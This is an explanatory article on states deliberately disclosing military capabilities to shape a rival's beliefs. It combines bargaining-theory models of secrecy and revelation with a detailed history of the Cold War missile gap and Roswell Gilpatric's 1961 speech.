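# Deliberate disclosure of military capabilities to change an adversary's beliefs

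## Why states reveal or hide what their forces can do

Deliberate disclosure of military capabilities means intentionally letting a rival learn what one's own forces can or cannot do, in the hope of changing how the rival thinks and acts. Armed forces normally hide the range of their missiles, the noise of their submarines and the gaps in their air defences, and governments imprison people who reveal such things. But governments sometimes reveal these secrets themselves, in a speech, at a parade, or through a test that they know foreign satellites will detect. The best-documented cases come from the Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union. Iraq, Russia and China have since had to choose between disclosure and secrecy, as have the firms that build artificial intelligence, whose rivalry some theorists model as a race.

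The choice is difficult because a state cannot deter a rival with a weapon the rival has never heard of, but revealing the weapon may prompt a countermeasure. Deterrence means persuading the rival that an attack would do it more harm than good. *Getting More Deterrence Out of Deliberate Capability Revelation*, Kevin Lewis's 1989 study for the US Air Force, illustrated the danger of secrecy with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a device that will answer a nuclear attack by destroying all life on earth, but has not yet announced it when an American general sends his bombers. Lewis thought that the United States of the 1980s ran a milder form of the same risk, because more and more of its strength lay in secret programmes. The better it hid them, the more Soviet planners might overrate their own chances in a war.

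The political scientists Green and Long (2017) pointed out in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that the film leaves out the second half of the problem. A clandestine capability loses much or all of its value once the rival knows how it works, whereas the film's device would still have worked after being announced, just as a tank still works after the enemy has seen it. Green and Long's example is the alleged American effort to disable North Korean missiles by cyber and electronic means. If North Korean engineers learn which flaw the Americans exploit, they can repair it. The United States could claim that it can stop the missiles and refuse to say how, but Green and Long expect that such a claim would not be believed. A demonstration would be convincing, but it would also show the North Koreans what to fix.

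Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, described the Pentagon's position in 2016: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." This leaves open which weapons to reveal and which to conceal. Green and Long (2020) partly answer that question in *Conceal or Reveal*, arguing that states reveal a capability more readily when they could duplicate it and when they doubt that the rival can respond.

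### Capability and resolve

Capability disclosure shows what a state or firm can do, which is separate from its resolve, or willingness to fight and accept the losses. A rival can be well informed about one and badly wrong about the other. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives an example of each mistake.

In July 1914 German leaders misjudged Russia's resolve. On 18 July the German foreign secretary told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador to Russia that his country would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave such warnings little weight.

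Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders underestimated Japan's army. They believed they could almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at even, provided it attacked at once. Japan had a much better intelligence service, and its leaders knew what a decade of reform and training had done for an army that had seen little fighting. The Tsar did not want a war in Asia, but he refused real concessions over Korea and Manchuria because he thought Japan would have to settle for less. Fearon argues that Japan could not have corrected him. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its troops, and revealing how it planned to win would have reduced its chances.

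Capability and resolve also call for different evidence. An inspector can count missiles and a radar can track a test flight, but no one can directly observe a government's willingness to lose a city. States therefore convey resolve mostly through acts that a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising troops, stationing them abroad, or making public commitments that would hurt leaders politically at home if they broke them. Some acts show both, such as building an expensive weapon, which shows that a state has the weapon and cares enough to pay for it.

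### Private information and the incentive to misrepresent it

Fearon asks why rational states fight at all. War destroys things that both sides value, so some division of whatever they dispute should leave both better off than fighting. In his example, two players can agree on how to split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. If both are certain they will win, however, each values fighting at $80, and no split of $100 can give both players $80.

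Rational leaders can hold such conflicting estimates when each has private information, meaning facts about its own forces, plans or will that the other side lacks. But private information alone does not explain a war, because the two sides could share this information and avoid the losses of fighting. Fearon places the cause in "whatever it is that prevents its disclosure", and that obstacle is the incentive to misrepresent. A state gains by exaggerating its strength when it hopes for concessions, and by hiding it when it fears a countermeasure or hopes to strike first. Its rival understands both incentives and therefore discounts what it hears.

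In game theory, cheap talk is a claim that the speaker can make without giving anything up, whether or not the claim is true. Fearon adds it to his model by letting the threatened state announce anything it likes before the challenger decides how much to demand. If the challenger demanded less after a tough announcement, every state, strong or weak, would make one, and the challenger would learn nothing from it. In the equilibrium Fearon describes, the challenger makes the same demand whatever it hears, and the risk of war is the same as if the threatened state had said nothing.

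Fearon acknowledges that this result has limits, since states that meet repeatedly in similar disputes can build reputations, and costless talk can affect some other kinds of bargaining. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Robert Trager argues that even costless threats can convey information, because a threat may damage relations well beyond the issue at hand, which gives a state that cares little about the issue a reason not to make one. But his argument concerns intentions, and it is harder to see what would similarly deter a state from making false claims about a missile.

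Robert Jervis had worked on the same difficulty in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). He separated signals, which an actor can send whether or not they are true, from indices, which are hard to fake because they are tied to what they reveal. A statement that a missile can fly 10,000 kilometres is a signal, while a flight of that distance tracked by the rival's own radar is an index. *Robert Jervis*, Jack Snyder's profile of his colleague, equates signals with what later theorists called cheap talk and indices with what they called costly signals. The match is close but not exact, because a costly signal persuades when a weak state would be unwilling to send it, whereas many indices persuade because a weak state could not produce them at all.

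Indices matter more for capabilities than for resolve, but a state can stage them too, since an empty missile casing on a parade truck looks much like a full one. The rival has to judge how closely the evidence is tied to the capability, and usually wants to check it with instruments that the disclosing state does not control. A state may also gain credibility through sacrifice. *Signaling strength with handicaps* (2022) presents a model in which strong states prove their strength by deliberately making their forces less effective, which works because strong states fight better under the handicap than weak ones do. By extension, a government that gives away a valuable secret may gain some credibility from the loss, if the rival can see that the secret was valuable.

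### A bargaining example

Fearon's example of a prize worth 100 can also show when revealing a secret is worthwhile. Suppose states A and B dispute the prize, and war would cost each of them 10. A has a secret weapon and would win with probability 0.7, but B, unaware of the weapon, estimates that probability at 0.4.

A values war at 70 minus the cost of 10, or 60. B believes that it would win with probability 0.6, so it values war at 60 minus 10, or 50. A will accept no less than 60 and B no less than 50, but the prize is only 100, so no split can satisfy both. Their disagreement about who would win is worth 30 points, more than the combined war cost of 20 that would otherwise push them towards a deal.

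Now suppose that A can prove the weapon exists, at no cost and without making it less effective. B then lowers its estimate of its own chance of winning to 0.3 and of the value of war to 20. It will now concede up to 80. A still wants at least 60, so any division that gives A between 60 and 80 is at least as good as war for both sides. Splitting that range evenly gives A 70, 10 more than it would expect from fighting.

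Proving a capability usually has a drawback. Suppose instead that B learns enough from the disclosure to build a countermeasure, which cuts A's chance of winning from 0.7 to some lower figure, p'. War is then worth 100p' − 10 to A, and B will concede up to 100p' + 10. If the two split that range evenly, A gets 100p'. A would have got 60 by keeping the secret and fighting, so disclosure is better for A only if p' is above 0.6.

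| A's chance after the countermeasure (p') | Range of settlements for A | Even split | Compared with 60 from a secret war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (no countermeasure) | 60 to 80 | 70 | 10 better |
| 0.65 | 55 to 75 | 65 | 5 better |
| 0.60 | 50 to 70 | 60 | equal |
| 0.50 | 40 to 60 | 50 | 10 worse |

At p' = 0.65, A should reveal the weapon and settle for 65. At p' = 0.5, it should keep the weapon secret and fight, even though B, if it knew about the weapon, would concede more than A can expect to gain from war. Both sides lose as a result, though neither is acting irrationally. A can give up 0.1 of its chance of winning without ending up worse off, because settling avoids a war in which it would lose 10.

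The threshold depends on how the two sides bargain. If A could make a take-it-or-fight offer, it would get the top of the range, and disclosure would benefit it at any p' above 0.5. If B made the offer instead, A would get only 100p' − 10, and any effective countermeasure would make disclosure a mistake. The cost of war also matters. If it rose from 10 to 30 for each side, a bargain would be possible before A revealed anything, because A would accept 40 and B, still ignorant of the weapon, would concede up to 70. A would then not need disclosure to avoid war and could only hope to use it to get better terms.

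The example also assumes that B's estimate stays fixed until A discloses, which makes secrecy look better than it is. Fearon notes that rational leaders should distrust their own estimates, because they know that the other side has information they lack. If A turns down an offer that looks generous, B should consider that A may be stronger than it thought. The example also ignores how long a countermeasure takes. If it takes ten years to build, A keeps most of its 0.7 for much of the decade, whereas changing radio codes may take only a week.

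A may also stay silent to preserve surprise, which helps on the battlefield. Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, observes that a strong state wants its opponent to think it strong while they bargain, but weak if they come to fight. In his model, the strong state may therefore pretend to be weak during the crisis itself. Slides by Slantchev (2008) set out the case behind the model, China's entry into the Korean War. Thomas Schelling, an economist and deterrence theorist, had puzzled over why China moved its troops into North Korea in secret. Doing so gave China a great tactical surprise, but it gave up any chance of stopping the American advance by showing its army.

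Lewis had doubts about an earlier step, in which B's leaders learn of the weapon and change their minds. He thought disclosure in a crisis would seldom be worthwhile. The weapon would have to be secret until the last moment, startling, and simple enough for political leaders to grasp at once, and the only one he could name that came close was the atomic bomb. Most revelations would impress technical staffs, whose reports become less persuasive as they pass up to the people who decide. Those people would also have entered the crisis for political reasons that a new weapon would not change. Lewis thought occasional disclosures in peacetime were more promising. After a few surprises, an enemy's planners might start to worry about what else they had missed, and its leaders might trust their estimates less. This effect is smaller than the jump from 0.4 to 0.7 in the example, but probably more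 common.

### When silence reads as weakness

In commerce, sellers who can prove the quality of their goods at no cost will normally do so, because buyers take silence as a bad sign. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed this in separate papers in 1981, and theorists call the process unravelling.

Suppose a state's chance of winning a war is equally likely to be 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and its rival concedes 100 times whatever it believes that chance to be. If nobody discloses anything, the rival assumes the average, 0.6, and concedes 60. A state at 0.9 does better by proving its strength and collecting 90. Once states at 0.9 always do this, a silent state can only be at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, so the rival concedes 50 to it. A state at 0.7 now gains by proving its strength too. The rival then concedes only 40 to a silent state, so a state at 0.5 also discloses. Only a state at 0.3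 stays silent, and the rival correctly infers its chance from its silence.

This result rests on assumptions that do not hold for military secrets, the first being that a state loses nothing by disclosing its strength. Suppose that any state that reveals its strength loses 25 points to countermeasures. A state at 0.9 still reveals its strength, because the 65 points it keeps are more than it can get by staying silent. A state at 0.7 would get 45 by revealing its strength and 50 by staying silent, so unravelling stops there. It stays silent, and the rival cannot tell it from states at 0.3 and 0.5.

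The result also requires proof that the rival can check, and checking a clandestine capability may reveal the details the rival needs to counter it. The rival must know that there is something to disclose. A car buyer knows that the car has an engine and can ask about it, but B in the bargaining example does not know that A's weapon exists, so B infers nothing from A's silence. Finally, the result requires that every state always wants to look as strong as it can, which Slantchev disputes. A quiet rival may be weak, or it may be protecting a weapon or preparing a surprise, so an intelligence service that reads silence as weakness will sometimes be badly wrong.

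### What a public announcement adds

States hold beliefs about each other's forces and also higher-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what someone else believes. Suppose A is weaker than it pretends, and B has learned this from a spy. As long as A does not know that B knows, A may keep bluffing, and may push a threat further than it would if it did. B can change A's behaviour by showing that it knows the truth, without telling A anything new about A's own forces.

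If state B discovers that state A is bluffing, it could tell A so in a private message. A would then know that B knows, and could back down without embarrassment. But A's allies, B's allies and the public in both countries would still believe the bluff, and A could keep using it to influence them. A public announcement comes closer to creating common knowledge, in which everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A's allies hear the news and know that B's allies have heard it, and a government that had kept its doubts about A to itself learns that others have the same grounds for doubt. Common knowledge is hard to create through private messages, even between two parties, because the sender cannot be sure that the right person read the message, and the reader cannot be sure that the sender knows they read it. However, a public announcement also humiliates A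 in front of the audiences it was trying to impress, and may leave its leaders feeling that they must rebuild their standing by other means.

When state A declares in public that it has a new weapon, it becomes common knowledge that A said so, but the claim may still be false or disbelieved. Fearon cites a relevant theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. If two parties are rational and this is common knowledge between them, their different estimates of the same event cannot also be common knowledge, because each would treat the other's estimate as evidence and revise its own. The theorem assumes that each side truly knows the other's estimate. This is hard to achieve between rivals, because when A says it is confident, its rival B suspects that A is only pretending to be.

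### What to ask of a historical case

These arguments suggest five questions about any disclosure in the historical record.

- What did the state reveal? It may have shown a whole weapon, or only its effects, or a number, or the fact that it could see the other side's forces. Lewis stressed that a state need not advertise every attribute of a system in order to deter with it.
- What did the rival already know? If its spies had the secret, the disclosure could change only higher-order beliefs. Lewis's worst case was a rival that had known for some time and had already built the countermeasure.
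- Why did the rival believe it, or fail to? The answer turns on whether the evidence was an index or mere talk, on whether the rival could check it independently, and on who did the checking. Keren Yarhi-Milo, writing about how states judge one another's intentions, argues that leaders and intelligence services find different indicators credible, because personal biases shape what individuals notice and organisational interests shape what agencies look for. The same may well hold for capabilities.
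- Could the rival counter it, at what cost and how soon? This is the p' of the bargaining example, and the disclosing government has to guess it in advance.
- What did the rival then do? A change of belief need not produce a change of conduct, and a rival may hide its reaction. Stalin, as Lewis notes, pretended to be unimpressed by the American atomic bomb until he had bombs of his own.

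## The missile gap and the Gilpatric speech of October 1961

In the late 1950s much of the American government believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) while the United States had a few dozen. People called this the missile gap. In mid-1961 the Soviet Union had only four ICBM launchers. American intelligence agencies worked out most of the truth that summer, during a crisis over Berlin, and in October the Kennedy administration had Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, declare publicly that the United States was far stronger. Soviet leaders learned from his speech that Washington knew how few missiles they had.

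### Real weapons, false numbers

At an air show in 1955, military attachés from NATO countries counted the same new Soviet bombers more than once. The historian Timothy Naftali, speaking at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, said that the aircraft flew a long loop beyond the horizon and passed overhead again. Fred Kaplan, a journalist who has written a history of nuclear strategy, said at the same event that American analysts projected 500 Soviet bombers by 1961, against about 100 American ones, based on the fly-past and the floor area of Soviet bomber factories.

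This "bomber gap" soon proved to be a myth. In July 1956 the CIA began deep flights over the Soviet Union with the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, and according to Gresham, a writer on military history, the flights exposed the myth within weeks. Kaplan instead credits CIA economists, who worked out over the following year that Soviet factories could not be producing bombers at anything like that rate. But most analysts still assumed that Soviet leaders wanted the means to attack the United States, so when the bombers failed to appear, they concluded that the Soviet Union had put its effort into missiles instead. Kaplan notes that the analysts expected 500 of those too.

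The Soviet organisers flew real bombers but faked their number, which the attachés had to infer. They managed this even though aircraft flying over trained observers ought to be an index in Robert Jervis's sense, and so hard to fake.

The missile deception also exaggerated the numbers of a real weapon. On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an ICBM, and on 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Two days after the August announcement, a U-2 photographed the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, so the Americans had good evidence that the missile existed but almost none about how many the Soviet Union was building. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a CIA study of the episode, dates the misleading Soviet statements from January 1957, some months before the successful test.

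Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, made many of the claims himself. In December 1958 he told the American senator Hubert Humphrey that he had a new rocket with a range of 9,000 miles and nowhere to test it. He asked Humphrey for his home town and circled Minneapolis on a map so that he would remember to spare it. The military history site Weapons and Warfare, which tells this story, also quotes his boast that Soviet missiles were coming out "like sausages from a machine". On 5 February 1959 Khrushchev publicly announced that "we have organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles".

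The CIA took these statements seriously, although they were cheap talk, which a rational rival should ignore. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a formerly secret history by the CIA analysts Parkinson and Potter, records that an agency paper of June 1959 accepted the claim of mass production as fact. The successful tests had given Khrushchev's other claims undeserved credibility, and Soviet secrecy made them almost impossible to check. Foreigners could not enter most of the country, and the CIA had no case officers there. Some Americans also gained from believing him. The Air Force wanted money for bombers and missiles, and the Democrats, including Senator John F. Kennedy, wanted to show that President Eisenhower had let the country fall behind.

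Khrushchev bluffed because he was weak and feared that the United States would exploit his weakness. Naftali, using Politburo records since opened by Russian archives, dates the main decision to late 1959, after Khrushchev's visit to the United States. Khrushchev thought the Soviet Union was spending too much on its forces and too little on consumers, whose new apartment blocks had collapsing balconies. He decided to cut conventional forces and put the military investment into missiles that would take years to develop, and his boasts were meant to hide Soviet weakness until they were ready.

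Khrushchev may also have known that American officials believed his tiny missile force was large. John Prados, another historian on the Kennedy Library panel, pointed out that William Whalen, an American army colonel who worked for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was spying for the Soviet Union and could read the national intelligence estimates. Whalen's access does not prove that Khrushchev saw the estimates.

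### How the American estimates came down

American intelligence agencies gave the president their joint judgment in National Intelligence Estimates, where any agency could dissent in a footnote. Their predictions of how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have in mid-1961 fell steeply as that date approached. The figures below come from Parkinson and Potter, except those for August 1960, which come from Bird and Bird. All are counts of launchers, or of missiles on launchers.

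| Date of estimate | Main figure for mid-1961 | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 | 185 | low end of the range |
| August 1960 | between the services' figures | about 200 | about 50 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 | at least 120 | "a few" |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 (in September) | expected faster growth | accepted the main figure |
| Analysis later in the 1960s | 4 | | |

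Some officers believed the Soviet Union had far more ICBMs. Daniel Ellsberg was then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the Air Force. He told The Real News Network that in August 1961 he visited the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, and staff there told him that their commander, General Thomas Power, believed the Soviet Union had 1,000 ICBMs.

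The number of Soviet missiles mattered because American bombers sat on a limited number of airfields. A government commission had warned of a year of maximum danger, which Kaplan recalled as 1961, when a surprise missile attack might leave the United States too weak to retaliate in strength. According to the August 1960 estimate, if the Air Force's forecast was right, Soviet planners would have "high assurance" by mid-1961 of damaging most of the bomber bases in their opening salvo. Under the CIA's forecast, they would have it late that year. If the Army and Navy were right, the Soviet Union could devastate American cities but not disarm the United States.

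Analysts overestimated the Soviet missile force mainly because they did not know that Soviet leaders had decided to build very few of their first ICBM, which NATO called the SS-6. The rocket worked well for space launches but was a poor weapon, because its fuel could not stay in its tanks for long and it needed huge support facilities. Tests of the SS-6 continued, however, and analysts reasonably took them as a sign that it would be widely deployed.

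By April 1960 an interagency group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on missile production, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would take up to 500,000 construction workers, and a project that large should have left traces. The Air Force replied that the search was incomplete. The U-2 had missed large parts of the Soviet Union, and its flights there stopped for good after Soviet air defences shot down Francis Gary Powers on 1 May 1960. To disprove a large missile force, analysts needed pictures of nearly every possible site.

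In August 1960 the CIA recovered film from CORONA, its secret photographic satellite programme. That single mission produced more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. A CORONA satellite first photographed an ICBM site in December. Meanwhile, analysts were piecing together reports of a disaster at Tyuratam in October 1960, when a new type of missile exploded and killed or injured hundreds of people. The accident showed that a successor to the SS-6 was already close to flight, which made a large SS-6 force less likely.

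Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who spied for the CIA and the British, first met his handlers in April 1961. According to their report of 16 May, he called the missile gap a hoax. He said that the Soviet ICBM programme was practically non-existent and that Khrushchev cared more about appearing to have a huge one than about the programme itself. He added that the Soviet Union would eventually have the missiles, because the whole economy was working towards them.

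Analysts did not at first discard years of work on the word of one new informant. The June estimate was still 50 to 100 launchers, and it left open whether evidence was lacking because the Soviets had hidden their missiles well or because they had few. Satellite photographs from June and July then revealed two ICBM complexes, while other improved coverage showed that many suspected sites had no missiles or were only in the early stages of construction. In early September a panel of outside experts concluded that no more than 25 launch pads were operational and that the Soviet missiles could not carry out an adequate first strike. On 21 September the agencies adopted an estimate of 10 to 25 launchers and said they did not expect the force to grow much in the coming months.

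### Ten to twenty-five, or four

Ellsberg gives a different figure for the same month. He says a Pentagon colleague breached security in September 1961 by showing him a new estimate of four Soviet ICBMs. The American Prospect (1994) also describes an estimate, from later in 1961, of four missiles, all on low alert at Plesetsk in northern Russia. The New York Review of Books repeats the number and the place in its review of Ellsberg's memoir *The Doomsday Machine*.

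The Soviet Union almost certainly had four launchers. Parkinson and Potter's figures for actual launchers, based on analysis of the whole Soviet programme during the 1960s, are four in mid-1960, four in mid-1961 and 38 in mid-1962. The agencies endorsed the range of 10 to 25 while some of the country was still poorly photographed, so it had to allow for launchers they had not found.

It is less certain that anyone in Washington had settled on four by September. Parkinson and Potter write that analysts did not firmly identify Plesetsk as an SS-6 complex until a satellite mission in 1962. But a CIA task force had already assessed Plesetsk as an ICBM site in a report, so Ellsberg may have seen a count of the launchers analysts thought they could identify. Or he may have attached a later figure to an earlier memory. He remembers the other 1961 estimates as higher than they are in the June document,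 with about 120 for the CIA instead of 50 to 100, and 160 for the State Department instead of 75 to 125.

Whether the Soviet Union had four launchers or 25 made little difference to what Washington could now say, because neither number was enough to destroy the American bomber force in a surprise attack.

### Denials without proof

American officials said there was no missile gap well before they could show it. In January 1960 Thomas Gates, Eisenhower's secretary of defense, told Congress that the gap had disappeared because analysts now estimated what the Soviet Union intended to build rather than what it could build. Senators were unimpressed. Gates's predecessor had testified a year earlier that the Soviet Union might soon have three times as many missiles as the United States, and Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the government had changed its method. Allen Dulles, the director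 of the CIA, answered him at a closed hearing, but without photographs of the deployment areas he could only argue from the pace of Soviet tests.

Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his presidential campaign. Day's *Of myths and missiles* shows that Dulles gave him a detailed intelligence briefing in the summer of 1960 that covered the gap. The briefing does not prove that Kennedy knew the gap was false, because in the estimate of 1 August Dulles himself favoured a projection of 400 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963.

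Kennedy's secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, then contradicted him. McNamara and his deputy, Gilpatric, went through the intelligence estimates soon after taking office. By February or March 1961, Gilpatric told the broadcaster WGBH, they had concluded that the gap was in America's favour in number of missiles, megatons, reliability and accuracy. McNamara told reporters so at a Pentagon background briefing in February. Gilpatric called the news a "3-day wonder", and the White House was very embarrassed. Kennedy later joked about it. In a taped White House conversation, McNamara blamed the myth on patriotic but emotional people in the Pentagon, and Kennedy included himself among the patriotic and misguided.

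McNamara's February briefing did little to show Moscow that its bluff had failed. He was talking to American reporters about a domestic debate, and the White House's reaction gave Soviet readers reason to doubt that he spoke for the president. He was also more confident than the evidence justified, since the intelligence agencies' estimate four months later still allowed for up to 100 Soviet launchers.

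### Deciding to tell Khrushchev

By September the evidence was much stronger and the crisis was worse. Khrushchev was using the threat of nuclear war to push the Western powers out of Berlin, where American, British and French garrisons held the western half of a city deep inside communist East Germany. Weapons and Warfare describes the Americans' choice of whether to let Khrushchev know they had seen through his boasts. He might then behave more cautiously, but he might also feel threatened and hurry to build the missiles he lacked. He would also learn how good American intelligence had become.

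The secret did not last long. On 25 September, four days after the new estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop reported its main finding in the *Washington Post*. Alsop had been a leading promoter of the missile gap claim. He now wrote that the maximum number of Soviet ICBMs was "well under 50", too few for Soviet leaders to consider a surprise attack.

Kennedy was more careful. At a news conference on 11 October, a reporter asked him whether he had done enough to convince Soviet leaders that the United States would meet force with force in Berlin. Kennedy listed what his administration had added to American forces since January and said nothing about the Soviet side. Khrushchev replied the following week at the congress of the Soviet Communist Party, a few days before Gilpatric spoke. Khrushchev said that the socialist camp was now stronger than its enemies and announced that the current Soviet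 series of nuclear tests would end with a 50-megaton bomb.

### Who wrote the speech, and why Gilpatric gave it

Gilpatric described the drafting of the speech in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting). McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, prepared parts of the text, and "people like Adam Yarmolinsky", an assistant to McNamara, prepared others. McNamara and Gilpatric worked on it together, and then Gilpatric took it over and sent it to Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, who made changes and cleared it. Kennedy read it in advance.

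Ellsberg also says he drafted part of the speech, and *Daniel Ellsberg* (Hawkins, 2023), a review of his life and work, quotes him on "my draft passages for the Gilpatric speech". By his account, those passages warned that Soviet divisions would risk American first use of nuclear weapons if they blocked American patrols on the roads to Berlin. He had earlier drafted language for Kennedy that called Khrushchev's bluff. Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, warned him that it did not suit Kennedy's more conciliatory style, and Kennedy did not use it.

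These accounts are compatible. Gilpatric's phrase "people like" could include a consultant whose paragraphs reached the Pentagon's drafters, and Ellsberg claims to have written only passages of the speech. Hawkins treats the whole speech as Ellsberg's work, which is hard to reconcile with the number of senior people who wrote, changed and approved it.

On 21 October 1961 Gilpatric gave the speech to the Business Council, a group of leading company executives, at The Homestead in Hot Springs, Virginia (CIA archive, *Address by Roswell L. Gilpatric, Deputy Secretary of Defense*, 1961). Kaysen's objection suggests why Kennedy did not give it himself. If the president had personally told Khrushchev that he was weak, each leader's prestige would have been at stake in the other's reply. A deputy secretary could list American forces, in what *Weapons and Warfare* calls a deliberately dry presentation,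 and leave the president free to take a milder tone. Kennedy's own history with the missile gap would also have made it awkward for him to dismiss it.

However, a government can disown a junior speaker, and Soviet officials might have dismissed Gilpatric as speaking only for the Pentagon. To prevent this, the administration let its approval be known. Time printed long excerpts and reported that both the State Department and the president had approved the text.

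### Berlin and the allies

Gilpatric recalled that the speech had two purposes. The first was to convince the Soviet Union that the United States was ready to meet any threat in the Berlin area. He opened the speech with the Berlin crisis, listing the larger garrison, the higher draft calls and the roughly 150,000 reservists Kennedy had called up. He then said that these were quick measures and that America's real strength in Berlin was much more broadly based. The second purpose, he told WGBH, was to show Khrushchev that the administration did not feel weak after the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs that April.

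The other purpose was to persuade the NATO allies to accept flexible response, a strategy of meeting a limited attack with limited means before turning to nuclear weapons. This required larger conventional armies. News of American nuclear superiority could weaken the case for them, since a European minister could answer that superior bombers made more troops unnecessary. Gilpatric addressed this in the speech by saying that if the West had only "the big ones", a small communist advance could force it to choose between risking general war and retreating.

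Superiority also helped the case for troops by addressing allies' doubts. An ally that thought the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles might doubt that the United States would risk its own cities for Europe, and might see talk of conventional forces as a sign that Washington was backing away from its nuclear promise. Gilpatric told the Europeans that the promise stood and that the extra divisions would supplement it. He did not rule out tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near the battlefield, even in a limited war. Straight after the speech he went to Europe to meet the British, Italian and West German defence ministers. He thought that having the figures public made those talks easier, but he offered no other measure of the speech's effect on the ministers.

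### What the speech revealed and what it kept back

Most of the figures described American forces. Gilpatric listed 600 heavy bombers and many more medium bombers that could reach the Soviet Union by refuelling in flight. He mentioned six submarines carrying Polaris missiles and dozens of ICBMs. Carrier aircraft and forces based near the Soviet Union could deliver hundreds of megatons more, and American nuclear delivery vehicles of every kind numbered in the tens of thousands. He also described planned additions, including more Polaris submarines and a larger capacity to produce Minuteman, a new ICBM.

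The speech turned on a comparison. Gilpatric said that the United States had a second-strike capability, meaning the power to retaliate after absorbing an attack, "at least as extensive as what the Soviets can deliver by striking first". Let U be the destructive power of the American forces before an attack, S that of the entire Soviet force, and f the share of the American forces that a Soviet surprise attack would destroy. He was claiming that

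U × (1 − f) ≥ S.

For example, if American forces were ten times as powerful as Soviet forces, the claim would hold even if a surprise attack destroyed 90 per cent of the American forces.

No one who believed the 1960 forecasts could have made this claim honestly. On the Air Force's projection, Soviet missiles could by then have damaged most of the bomber bases, so f would have been high and S large. With 25 launchers, both would be much smaller. Dulles had told the Senate in January 1960 that about a fifth of Soviet test missiles failed after launch. At that rate, 25 missiles would deliver about 20 warheads, and four would deliver about three. Soviet bombers and submarines would add to the total, but according to Penkovsky's material, few bombers were on alert and submarines were stuck in port. A Soviet analyst who had read the earlier American estimates could therefore infer from Gilpatric's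 sentence that Washington had drastically cut its estimate of Soviet missiles.

Gilpatric never gave that figure. A public claim of 10 to 25 would have exposed the limits of American knowledge as well as its strength, because Soviet leaders knew the true number and would have seen that the American estimate was still too high. He also did not say how the United States got its information. The satellites were so secret that a Top Secret clearance did not cover them, and Ellsberg says that only a handful of people at RAND had heard of them. Gilpatric also had to protect Penkovsky, who was still passing documents to the West.

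This secrecy made the new estimate hard for Americans to believe. Ellsberg writes that a figure of four seemed incredible to anyone used to Air Force or CIA numbers, and that the evidence for it came from a kind of intelligence most specialists did not know existed. He believed it because people had told him about the satellites without permission. Newspaper readers in 1961 had only the word of the government, whose leader had until recently been saying the opposite.

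Soviet leaders were much better placed to judge Gilpatric's claims, because they could compare what he said about their forces with their own records and see that he was right. But they could not tell from this alone whether he knew the facts or was bluffing and happened to be correct. American officials had claimed to be ahead before, and a government worried about Berlin had good reason to sound confident.

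### The briefings as a second channel

The administration backed up the speech with far more detailed briefings for NATO governments, which, according to *Weapons and Warfare*, came "complete with pictures". American officials knew that Soviet agents had penetrated some of those governments, so anything shown to the allies in confidence was likely to reach Moscow.

Gilpatric could make only a general claim about the balance of forces in public, but his colleagues could support it in closed briefings with photographs of particular Soviet sites. Soviet officers who obtained the photographs could check them against what they had built. An accurate photograph of a launcher would show that the United States had located it, because no one could produce such a picture by guessing. The photographs would also be more persuasive if the Soviets had stolen them, since an intelligence service tends to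 trust a stolen document more than one its rival hands over.

Soviet officers might have suspected that the Americans wanted them to have the material, but that would not have made the photographs any less accurate.

Soviet experts who saw the pictures through this channel could work out something about the camera and the area it covered, and could then hide missiles better or build decoys. Washington was in effect keeping the satellites secret from the American public while accepting that Soviet intelligence might learn a good deal about them. The risk was easier to accept because the Soviet Union would have found it hard to conceal large launch complexes from a satellite that could return repeatedly. *Weapons and Warfare* judges it almost certain that the KGB, the Soviet security service, picked up the briefings, but this does not establish which pictures Khrushchev or his generals saw.

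### What changed in Moscow

The disclosure changed Soviet leaders' beliefs about what Washington knew. It gave them hardly any new facts about weapons, since they knew their own missile force and much of what Gilpatric said about American bombers and submarines was already public.

| | Does Washington know the Soviet force is small? | Does Moscow know that Washington knows? | Do the allies know? |
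|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1960 | no | nothing yet to know | no |
| 21 September 1961 | yes | probably not | no |
| After Alsop's column | yes | has reason to suspect it | have reason to suspect it |
| After the speech and briefings | yes | yes, if it accepted the evidence | yes, if they accepted the evidence |

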